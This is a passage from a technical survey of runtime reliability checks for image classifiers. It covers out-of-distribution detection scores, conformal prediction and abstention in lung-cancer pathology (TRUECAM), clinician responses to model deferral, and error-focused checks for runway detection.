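Here φ(x) is the original representation and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest normalised training vector. After normalisation only direction matters, so two vectors at an angle of 60° are always a distance of 1 apart. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on a standard classifier when the vectors were not normalised. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and set the threshold using only familiar data.

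The table gives FPR95 for the two scores on the same CIFAR-10 network:

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The Mahalanobis score was better than nearest neighbours on three of the five data sets but did very poorly on the other two, so nearest neighbours had the better average.

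The nearest-neighbour check needs more memory than the Mahalanobis score because it stores a vector for every training image. For ImageNet and ResNet-50, it stores 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, or about 10 GB at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis score needs only 1,000 class means and one matrix, about 25 MB. An exact nearest-neighbour search also takes about 2.5 billion multiplications per image, comparable to running ResNet-50 itself. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search can find neighbours in milliseconds even among billions of images. Many medical data sets are small enough that the extra memory and computation don't matter. With 25,000 training images and 512 numbers per image, the vectors take up about 50 MB.

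### Combining distance with other signals

Some unfamiliar images stand out in the representation but not in the logits, and others do the reverse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, therefore combine the two. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate detectors on ImageNet, sets out the calculation:

1. Find the directions in which the training representations vary most.
2. For a new input, compute the residual, which is the part of its representation that lies outside those directions.
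3. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant α to get a "virtual logit". α is the average highest logit on the training data divided by the average residual length.
4. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the score.

Suppose the average highest logit is 8 and the average residual length is 2, so α = 4. Two images have the same logits, (8, 2, 1), so no score based on the logits alone could separate them. Their residuals have lengths 1 and 3, so their virtual logits are 4 and 12, which give scores of 0.02 and 0.98.

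In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) trained a second model that combines Mahalanobis distance, two measures of uncertainty and a learned confidence value to estimate the size of each prediction's error. They converted this estimate into a trust score from 0 to 100, which is easier to act on than a distance. But they had emissions measurements for only one of 57 turbines, so they could not check the scores on the other 56.

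### The Invisible Gorilla study

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested whether detection depends on how closely an artefact resembles the region a classifier uses for its decision. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

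Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers on images without the relevant artefacts, then tested 40 detectors on images that contained them:

| Collection | Classifier's task | Training images | Artefacts in the unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or no findings | 5,213 | Artificial squares covering 1% of the image |
| ISIC, skin lesions | Malignant or benign | 25,266 | Ink marks or colour charts |
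| MVTec-AD, metal nuts | Type of defect | 286 | Ink |
| MVTec-AD, pills | Type of defect | 233 | Ink |

For the skin images, they compared each artefact's average colour with that of the lesions, a reddish brown. They classed red ink and red, orange or yellow charts as similar, and green, purple or black ink and green, blue, black or grey charts as dissimilar. They excluded charts that covered at least 10% of the image because these were easy to detect in any colour.

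The table gives AUROC averaged over 25 trained ResNet-18 networks:

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Length of the representation | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| ViM | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

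The Mahalanobis score detected red ink much better than ink in other colours. The gap also appeared with other architectures, and on VGG-16 the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.52, close to chance. This contradicts the common expectation that artefacts are harder to detect the more they look like the training data.

Across the ink and chart tests, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for scores that use hidden layers and 1.5 points for scores based on the output or the last hidden layer. The output-based scores were not necessarily better, because the softmax baseline was already close to chance on similar charts and had little room to fall.

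The missed artefacts affected the diagnoses. Classification accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink. The Mahalanobis check often missed even red ink. With a threshold that accepted 80% of clean images, it also accepted 54% of images with red ink and 64% of those with other ink.

### How strong the evidence is

The size of the effect is uncertain because only 22 images contained red ink alone. Anthony and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals and a very small p-value, but these reflect variation between the 25 networks, which were all tested on the same few images. The gap was only 1.3 percentage points for colour charts, which appeared in many more images.

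They also recoloured the charts digitally, which rules out other differences between the images. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC was 0.96 for charts changed to the average lesion colour and 0.94 for those changed to black. This supports the claim that colour affects detection, but the difference is far smaller than for ink.

The X-ray experiment gives the clearest evidence that the region of interest matters. The heart is a bright area in these images, and AUROC for detecting the added squares fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from very bright to very dark. Anthony and colleagues then darkened the heart in every training image and trained new networks. For these networks, AUROC instead fell by 4.3% from dark squares to bright ones. If detection depended only on how unusual a square's brightness was, darkening the hearts should have made dark squares harder to detect.

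The metal-nut test adds little evidence. Nearest neighbours scored 0.71 on one ink colour and 0.37 on the other, but there were only eight images of each, and the two inks were almost equally far from the average colour of the nuts. Blue is labelled similar and black dissimilar in the colour measurements, but these labels are reversed in the captions to the detailed results.

### Removing colour-sensitive directions

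Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how the Mahalanobis score weights directions. The score divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of 2 contributes 16 where the variance is 0.25 and 1 where the variance is 4. In their skin classifiers, the directions that separated similar from dissimilar artefact colours tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a large change in colour could add little to the score.

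Their remedy removes some of these directions before computing the distance:

1. Find the principal directions of variation in the training representations.
2. Measure how well each direction separates artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours.
3. Take the five directions that separate them best as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Replace each representation F with (I − UUᵀ)F, which removes its components along those directions.

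They chose the directions using colour charts and tested the result on ink. The table gives AUROC:

| Score | Red ink, before | Red ink, after | Other ink, before | Other ink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.758 |
| Length of the representation | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.529 | 0.745 |
| XOOD-M | 0.808 | 0.685 | 0.639 | 0.610 |

The gap almost disappeared for the first two scores, and the Mahalanobis check took only about 2 milliseconds longer per image. But XOOD-M, another score based on hidden layers, got worse at detecting both groups. Removing ten directions instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.54 for red ink and 0.59 for other ink. The method needs examples of artefacts in both colour groups, so it can't be set up from familiar images alone.

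Anthony and colleagues also tried colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation during training. They consider it unreliable because it often left the gap in place and made several output-based scores worse. For the Mahalanobis score, however, light jitter raised AUROC to 0.86 for red ink and 0.71 for other ink, while lowering classification accuracy by 0.1 points. A developer using that score may care more about detecting both groups better than about the gap between them. Heavy jitter raised AUROC for other ink to 0.75 but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

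### Features that the network discards

Projection can help only if the representation still contains information about the artefact. A network can discard details that don't help it separate its classes, as may have happened in the final layers of Odor-Sight. Suppose a network for detecting enlarged hearts keeps only the width of the heart relative to the chest. An X-ray with a pacemaker then has the same representation as one without, provided that relative width is the same. Any distance formula will give both images the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

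The ink marks are a milder case. Detection of the marks improved after Anthony and colleagues removed five directions, so the remaining directions must have contained information about them. Without examples of an artefact, a developer can't tell whether a score is poor because the model lost the information or because the formula gives it too little weight.

A separate model can avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned. One method in the study uses a diffusion model to reconstruct each image and measures the error pixel by pixel. It was the only one of the 40 methods for which Anthony and colleagues reported no drop in the skin tests. But it took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score.

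### Mahalanobis++ and the length of representations

The Mahalanobis score also depends on the length of the representation, which can vary for reasons unrelated to how familiar the input is. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined this in ImageNet classifiers. If representations followed the Gaussian model, their lengths within a class would be nearly constant, because most samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre. In several networks the lengths varied much more than this, both within and between classes.

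A shared covariance matrix then fits some classes badly. Suppose two classes with equal numbers of images have representations with typical lengths of 20 and 2, and each class's sideways standard deviation is a tenth of its typical length. The variances are 4 and 0.04, so the shared variance is 2.02. An unfamiliar image 1 unit sideways from the second class is five of that class's standard deviations away, but this adds only 1²/2.02 ≈ 0.5 to its score. Dividing every representation by its length makes both standard deviations 0.1. If the unfamiliar image also has a length of 2, its deviation becomes 0.5, which adds 0.5²/0.1² = 25 to its score.

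Mahalanobis++ makes only this change. It normalises the training representations before computing the means and covariance, and normalises each new input in the same way. Developers don't have to retrain the classifier. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers with the five unfamiliar data sets from OpenOOD. The table gives FPR95 for the average of all 44 and for two vision transformers:

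| Score | Average of 44 models | SwinV2-B | ViT-B/16 (augreg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 40.0% | 54.3% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 35.7% | 26.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 26.7% | 28.3% |

Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation with regularisation. The representations in these two models already had fairly constant lengths, so normalisation had little to correct. A developer can check for this by comparing the lengths of the training representations within and between classes.

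The change also fixed a failure on very simple images. Black or single-colour images produce weak activations and therefore short representation vectors, and the original score often accepted these images. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with synthetic images of this kind and counted a test as failed if the check accepted at least 10% of them. The original score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on three networks, and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

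Anthony and colleagues did not include Mahalanobis++ in their comparison. Nearest-neighbour distance, which Sun and colleagues designed for normalised representations, had an even larger gap between ink colours than the original Mahalanobis score. Normalisation alone is therefore unlikely to remove the colour effect.

### Choosing a layer

Earlier layers retain more visual detail, and Lee and colleagues found that they often detected unfamiliar images better than the last one. The table shows the share of SVHN images that their checks caught on a CIFAR-10 network, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images:

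| Method | Unfamiliar images caught |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer and small changes to the input | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis, weighted sum over layers | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis, weighted sum and small changes to the input | 96.4% |

Using several layers helped about as much as making small changes to the input, and doing both worked best. Lee and colleagues learned the weight given to each layer by training a small detector on validation samples, although they report that tuning on familiar data alone preserved performance.

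In the skin study, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score varied widely between layers, and at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black ink. For each group of artefacts, Anthony and colleagues report the layer that performed best on that group, so a developer who has to choose one layer in advance should expect a lower AUROC. Anthony and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the best layer for one artefact was the worst for another.

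*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable to single intermediate layers, which seldom beat the last layer in its comparison of seven types of pretrained vision model on ImageNet. But the researchers fed each layer's representation into the model's final classification or projection step, which training had fitted to the last layer. Their result therefore concerns the confidence of predictions from earlier layers and doesn't rule out measuring distances in those layers.

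Averaging the scores of several layers worked better, mainly for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the combination of layers whose scores on familiar images are most concentrated, which requires no unfamiliar data. For one version of CLIP, this lowered average FPR95 from 45.6% to 29.0%. For another, the average fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but FPR95 on one of the four data sets rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Standard supervised transformers gained very little from combining layers.

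### Convolutional networks and transformers

The systematic comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggests which scores to try first on a given architecture. On convolutional networks, margin-based scores, which measure how far the leading class is ahead of the others, worked best for unfamiliar images close to the training data. Scores that use the geometry of the representation, such as the distance to a decision boundary, compared better with the others as the images differed more from the training data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured residuals or reconstruction errors.

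Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to how tightly the classes cluster. Scores based on class centres or decision boundaries did better when the clusters were tight and aligned with the classifier's weights, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the data did better when the clusters were looser. They did not test medical images, and the medical results they cite conflict. In one benchmark, no score beat the softmax baseline across all sources of failure, but in another, OpenMIBOOD, scores based on the representation performed best.

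They also tried to improve detection by projection, keeping only the directions of highest variance. This broadly helped on convolutional networks, and a version fitted separately to each predicted class helped on transformers. Anthony and colleagues instead removed directions that tended to have high variance, because those directions responded to the colour of artefacts. High variance alone therefore doesn't show whether a direction helps or hinders detection.

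## Cancer diagnosis from tissue slides: abstaining to meet an error target

After a runtime check, a diagnostic system must either report the model's diagnosis or refer the case to a pathologist. A referral takes a specialist's time, but a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. Developers can set the threshold for referral by weighing the harm from errors against the time spent on referrals, or by deciding the highest error rate they will accept.

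### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for known costs in 1970. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and rejecting the input (abstaining) costs c. If the most probable class has probability p, choosing it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Any less probable class has a higher expected cost. Rejecting is therefore cheaper than the best answer when c < 1 − p, which gives:

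reject if p < 1 − c

If a referral is a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, c = 0.2 and the model should answer only when p is at least 0.8. With two classes, p can't fall below 0.5, so abstaining is never better than answering if a referral is at least half as bad as an error.

The rule depends only on which side of the cut-off p lies. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96. But *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that class probabilities are hard to estimate with deep networks. If a network reports 0.9 for a group of slides but is right on only 70% of them, the rule accepts them at an expected cost of 0.3 each, when referring them would cost 0.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule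 is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes thresholds that depend on the class.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a target error rate and doesn't need accurate probabilities. It returns a prediction set, which is a list of labels meant to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and its developers have 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target. They proceed as follows:

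1. Run the trained model on the 99 cases.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90 as the threshold q. If the position isn't a whole number, round it up.
4. For a new case, compute the score that each label would have if it were correct, and put every label with a score of at most q into the set.

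If q is 0.65, a label needs a probability of at least 0.35 to enter the set:

| P(adenocarcinoma) | P(squamous cell) | Prediction set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Adenocarcinoma | Answer |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Both | Abstain |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | Squamous cell | Answer |

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score is at most q when it takes one of the first 90 places, so the set contains the correct label with probability 90/100. This holds for any model, but a poor model will return both labels more often.

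A very good model can produce empty sets. If q is below 0.5, the model classified at least 90 of the 99 calibration cases correctly, and a new case with probabilities near 50–50 gets no label. The system has to treat this as an abstention too.

### What the guarantee covers

Label coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label. Researchers also use "coverage" for a different quantity, the share of inputs that a system answers. In this example, conformal prediction guarantees an average label coverage of at least 90% if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent cases from one distribution meet this condition.

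The average is over calibration sets as well as patients, but a hospital will usually calibrate once and keep the threshold. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues measured the consequences in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), using a model that recognises nine types of colon tissue. At a 90% target, 19% of calibration sets with 10 cases gave a label coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only with 200 cases. With 99 cases, the standard deviation of label coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points.

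Label coverage can also differ between groups of patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a skin classifier used on 95% white and 5% black patients, where coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would still average just over 90%. In the paper's own test on seven skin conditions, coverage met the target overall but fell short for every condition, including melanoma, except ordinary moles. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) cites proofs that the guarantee can't be extended to each individual patient for arbitrary continuous distributions.

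Nor does the target apply to definite answers, meaning sets with exactly one label. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways in which a two-class model could reach 90% label coverage:

| Correct single label | Both labels | Wrong single label | Error rate among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification to developers who want to control the error rate among the cases a model answers. Developers use calibration data to look for a probability threshold above which they can say, with a chosen confidence, that the error rate is no higher than the target. Even if the model makes no mistakes above a threshold fixed in advance, developers need 59 answered calibration cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

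The guarantee fails when the data shift. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on images from three clinics, and its label coverage fell below the target on images from two others. Coverage also fell below the target when they changed only the proportion of tumour images. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

Recalibration can't help with semantic shift, such as a slide of healthy tissue given to a model whose only labels are two types of cancer, because no prediction set can contain the right label. An OOD check has to remove such slides before the conformal step.

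### How TRUECAM processes a slide

Zhang, Wang and colleagues combine the two steps in TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma (*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, June 2026). A digitised slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software first cuts it into tiles, often thousands.

TRUECAM modifies the network to make unfamiliar tiles easier to detect. Ordinary networks can give very different images nearly the same representation, as when a heart-size classifier ignores a pacemaker. TRUECAM uses spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch the distances between inputs. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the network then preserves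 relative distances. But limiting stretching doesn't by itself stop a layer from shrinking distances, so the detection tests are better evidence for this claim than the design.

The network then serves to remove uninformative tiles:

1. Zhang and colleagues gave every training tile the diagnosis of its slide, even if the tile showed only healthy tissue.
2. They grouped the tiles into three clusters by their representations. One contained mostly adenocarcinoma tiles, one mostly squamous cell tiles, and one a mixture.
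3. They measured how mixed each cluster was by the entropy of its labels, discarded the most mixed one, which held two-thirds of the tiles, and trained a new network on the rest.
4. For a new slide, the system discards tiles that fall into the mixed cluster and averages the predictions for the others.

This step raised accuracy by 2.8% on slides from the training collection and by 8.1% on slides from another collection. Discarding the same number of tiles at random lowered accuracy. A pathologist examined two slides without seeing the model's output and found that sample tiles from the ambiguous regions showed inflamed tissue, connective tissue or dead cells, with no features that distinguish the two cancers.

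TRUECAM next computes an OOD score for the slide, either from the highest class probabilities of its tiles or from the network's uncertainty about the tiles. Slides that score above the threshold go to a pathologist. The others go to the conformal step, which uses the nonconformity score described above and abstains if the prediction set contains both labels.

### Cohorts, errors and abstentions

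Zhang and colleagues used three collections of lung cancer slides:

| Collection | Adenocarcinoma slides | Squamous cell slides |
|---|---|---|
| TCGA, public | 467 | 474 |
| CPTAC, public | 644 | 662 |
| Queen Mary Hospital, Hong Kong | 2,645 | 478 |

They tested TRUECAM with Inception-v3, a standard image network, and with four pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many kinds of tissue image. They trained Inception-v3 from scratch on TCGA and kept 100 patients for calibration and 89 for testing. They averaged the results over 20 trained networks and 500 random splits of these 189 patients.

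The original network misclassified about 14 of the 89 test patients. With a 5% error target, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients and misclassified fewer than 4, which cut the error rate over all patients by 72%, to about 4.4%. Among the roughly 74 patients who received a definite answer, the error rate was about 5.3%. This slightly exceeds 5% but doesn't break the guarantee, which applies to the error rate over all patients.

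A 1% target reduced the error rate by 93.8% but led to many more abstentions. Zhang and colleagues compared the modified network with Monte Carlo dropout at this target, before adding tile removal. The modified network gave a correct definite answer for 7 more TCGA patients, an increase of 23.4%, which implies a total of only about 37 out of 89. For CPTAC, the implied total is about 66 out of 316. Tile removal increased the number of correct answers on CPTAC but not on TCGA. The method abstains so often partly because the calibration set is small. With 100 cases and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest of the 100 scores, so one unusual patient determines it.

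The foundation models had less room for improvement. Without abstention, TRUECAM's other changes lowered the error rate of one, UNI, by 10% and that of another, CONCH, by 8%. In one test, a third model, TITAN, already had an error rate below 5%, and conformal prediction with a 5% target produced empty sets.

### Detecting slides of normal lung tissue

Zhang and colleagues tested the OOD check on 218 slides of normal tissue from near lung tumours, which are hard to detect because they share many features with the cancer slides. As on ImageNet, the best score depended on the network. With Inception-v3, the score based on class probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the one based on uncertainty reached 0.91. The uncertainty score did better with the foundation models, reaching 0.98 for UNI and 0.99 for CONCH, compared with 0.97 and 0.85 for the probability score.

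With equal numbers of normal and cancer slides and the OOD check switched off, label coverage fell to 0.477, against a target of 0.95. The normal slides had no correct label, so even 95% coverage on the cancer slides would give a total of only 0.475. With the OOD check set to catch 98% of normal slides, label coverage rose to 0.931, but the check also flagged 13.1% of the cancer slides.

In this even mixture, 88% of the flags are correct, but only 7% would be if one slide in 100 were normal.

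TRUECAM compensates for the normal slides that the check misses by making the conformal step more conservative, a method known as conformal risk control. If 2% of the remaining slides had no correct label, the sets for the other 98% would need about 97% label coverage to bring overall coverage to 95%. Zhang and colleagues found that this adjustment kept label coverage close to the target across different proportions of normal slides, but increased abstentions.

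These results cover only one kind of unfamiliar slide, normal tissue, and Zhang and colleagues had examples of it when they chose the threshold. They acknowledge that the threshold might not perform as well on unexpected inputs. A slide of another cancer, for instance, might resemble one of the two lung cancers more closely than normal tissue does.

### Use at other hospitals

The CPTAC slides are the main test of whether a trained model works on data from elsewhere. For Inception-v3, Zhang and colleagues kept the TCGA-trained networks but recalibrated the conformal step with 100 CPTAC patients. Label coverage met the target on the other 316. This supports using the method at a new hospital that can supply its own labelled cases, but it doesn't show that the original threshold would work there.

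They also used the OOD score to exclude CPTAC slides that looked unlike the training data, with a threshold that would flag 20% of familiar slides. Accuracy improved on the remaining slides, and stricter thresholds improved it further. They did not establish how the two collections differed.

For the Hong Kong test, Zhang and colleagues trained new models on that hospital's own slides. TRUECAM improved the specialised model while using 38% fewer tiles, and it improved the foundation models in 15 of 16 comparisons. These results show that the training method works on another population, but not that a model trained elsewhere would be reliable in Hong Kong.

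### Differences between patient groups

A system can reach its overall target while abstaining much more often for some groups than for others. Zhang and colleagues compared average set sizes across groups, because a larger average means more cases with both labels. With Inception-v3 and a 10% error target, TRUECAM narrowed the gap between the racial groups with the largest and smallest average sets by 42% on TCGA and 27% on CPTAC, compared with conformal prediction on the original network. The gap between men and women narrowed by 52% and 73%. Differences in accuracy between racial groups also shrank, by 38% and 78%.

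The racial comparison on TCGA is weak because the three groups were white patients (678), all others (98) and patients whose race was not recorded (165). The fairness analysis also covers accuracy and set size but not label coverage. A group could have small sets that omit the correct label more often than other groups' sets do.

### The workload from deferred cases

At the 5% target, the conformal step deferred about 17% of the TCGA test patients. The OOD check, at the setting that caught 98% of normal slides, wrongly flagged 13.1% of in-scope cases. Depending on how much these groups overlap, pathologists would receive between 17% and 30% of the cases the model was built for, and the system would save work on the rest only if nobody rechecks them.

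Deferrals can also concentrate on the hardest patients. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied the method to prostate biopsies:

| Biopsies | Errors without conformal prediction | Errors with it | Flagged as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for cancer | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
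| Atypical tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

The system left four in five atypical tissue cases to the pathologist. If all three remaining errors were among the roughly 36 cases it answered, about 8% of those answers were wrong. The 2% figure is lower because it also counts the flagged cases.

Breast screening gives better evidence on workload, because two radiologists often read each mammogram. In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2025) let a model decide alone when it was certain and left the other cases to two radiologists. They used 41,469 past examinations from the Netherlands, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*. Radiologists had to read 61.9% of the examinations. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that cancer detection and recalls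 for further tests stayed comparable to those of ordinary double reading.

Extra work later in the process can offset some of the reduction in reading. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the software replaced the second radiologist but excluded 8.7% of cases, which still needed two human readers. The total number of readings fell by 46%, but cases needing arbitration rose from 891 to 2,158 at one centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. A Norwegian study, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that even halving the number of readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, since each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds and they have many other tasks.

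*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of language models in diagnosis, adds the option of asking for more information about the patient before sending a case to a specialist. This could help when the uncertainty comes from a missing test result.

### How clinicians respond when a model abstains

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians decide a deferred case as they would have without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which could occur in any combination.

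Each clinician first decided three cases alone. Jabbour and colleagues then randomly assigned them to see all of a model's predictions for six more cases, or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to mislead them. They used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the experiment measured the effect of abstention with an almost perfect check. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, to imitate some false alarms. The table covers only decisions on conditions for which the check would withhold the prediction:

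| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the level of clinicians working alone, but missed treatments stayed about 11 percentage points higher, a statistically significant increase. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

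Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Another possible reason is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not be the cause.

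The study used an online survey about treatment decisions, not real patients or tissue slides. Zhang and colleagues did not test TRUECAM with pathologists making the final diagnosis, so nobody knows whether its abstentions would have a similar effect. A trial would need to record errors on both deferred and answered cases. TRUECAM returns either one subtype or both, and pathologists may be less likely to misread that than a blank next to one condition in a list.

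## Runway detection for landing: rejecting errors or rejecting unfamiliar inputs

TRUECAM rejects unfamiliar slides and uncertain diagnoses in separate steps. Some researchers argue that runtime checks shouldn't target unfamiliarity, because a model can be wrong on familiar inputs and right on unfamiliar ones. A 2026 study of a system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft used the same images to compare rejecting unfamiliar inputs with rejecting errors.

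### Model scope as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a runtime check should detect a model's errors, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this. Their ideal check accepts every input the model gets right (the model scope) and rejects all others. They call this task out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. The scope is specific to one model, so retraining the network changes which inputs the ideal check should reject. An ideal OOD detector would stay the same, because it depends only on the training distribution.

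Nobody can know the full model scope, but developers can determine which inputs in a labelled test set belong to it, so Guérin and colleagues see no need to evaluate checks on a substitute task. They also point out that "in-distribution" has no clear boundary. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs step by step, and at one level a network's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. The definition of OOD doesn't determine whether those images count as OOD. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, judges checks by the model's errors for the same reason.

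### Why a perfect OOD detector can be the wrong choice

Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It gets 40 of the unfamiliar inputs and 45 of the 900 familiar ones wrong, for a total of 85 errors. The table compares a perfect OOD detector with an imperfect check designed to detect errors. Each flags 100 inputs.

| | Perfect OOD detector | Imperfect error check |
|---|---|---|
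| Unfamiliar inputs flagged | 100 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 0 of 900 | 55 of 900 |
| Errors caught | 40 of 85 | 60 of 85 |
| Correct answers withheld | 60 | 40 |
| Error rate on answered inputs | 5.0% | 2.8% |

The perfect detector would score far higher on an OOD benchmark, even though it lets through 45 errors instead of 25 and withholds more correct answers. But if all 100 unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, the model gets every one of them wrong, and the perfect detector catches 100 of 145 errors without withholding any correct answers.

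Guérin and colleagues measured these effects on three image data sets. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with covariate shifts such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to make a network fail. Running two networks on each pair gave 54 tests. They simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known labels.

On new classes, the monitor caught a median of less than 93% of errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. Under covariate shifts and attacks, it caught a smaller share of errors, and many of the images it flagged were ones the network had classified correctly.

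The share of errors an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If a model errs on 5% of familiar images and every unfamiliar image shows a new class, a perfect detector catches 95% of errors when half the images are unfamiliar, but only 17% when one in 100 is.

They also compared six real checks, which ranked differently for catching errors than for catching unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training examples' representations and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer for catching errors. Every check except Outside-the-Box used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, so the results don't show how well those five would work with a threshold set in advance.

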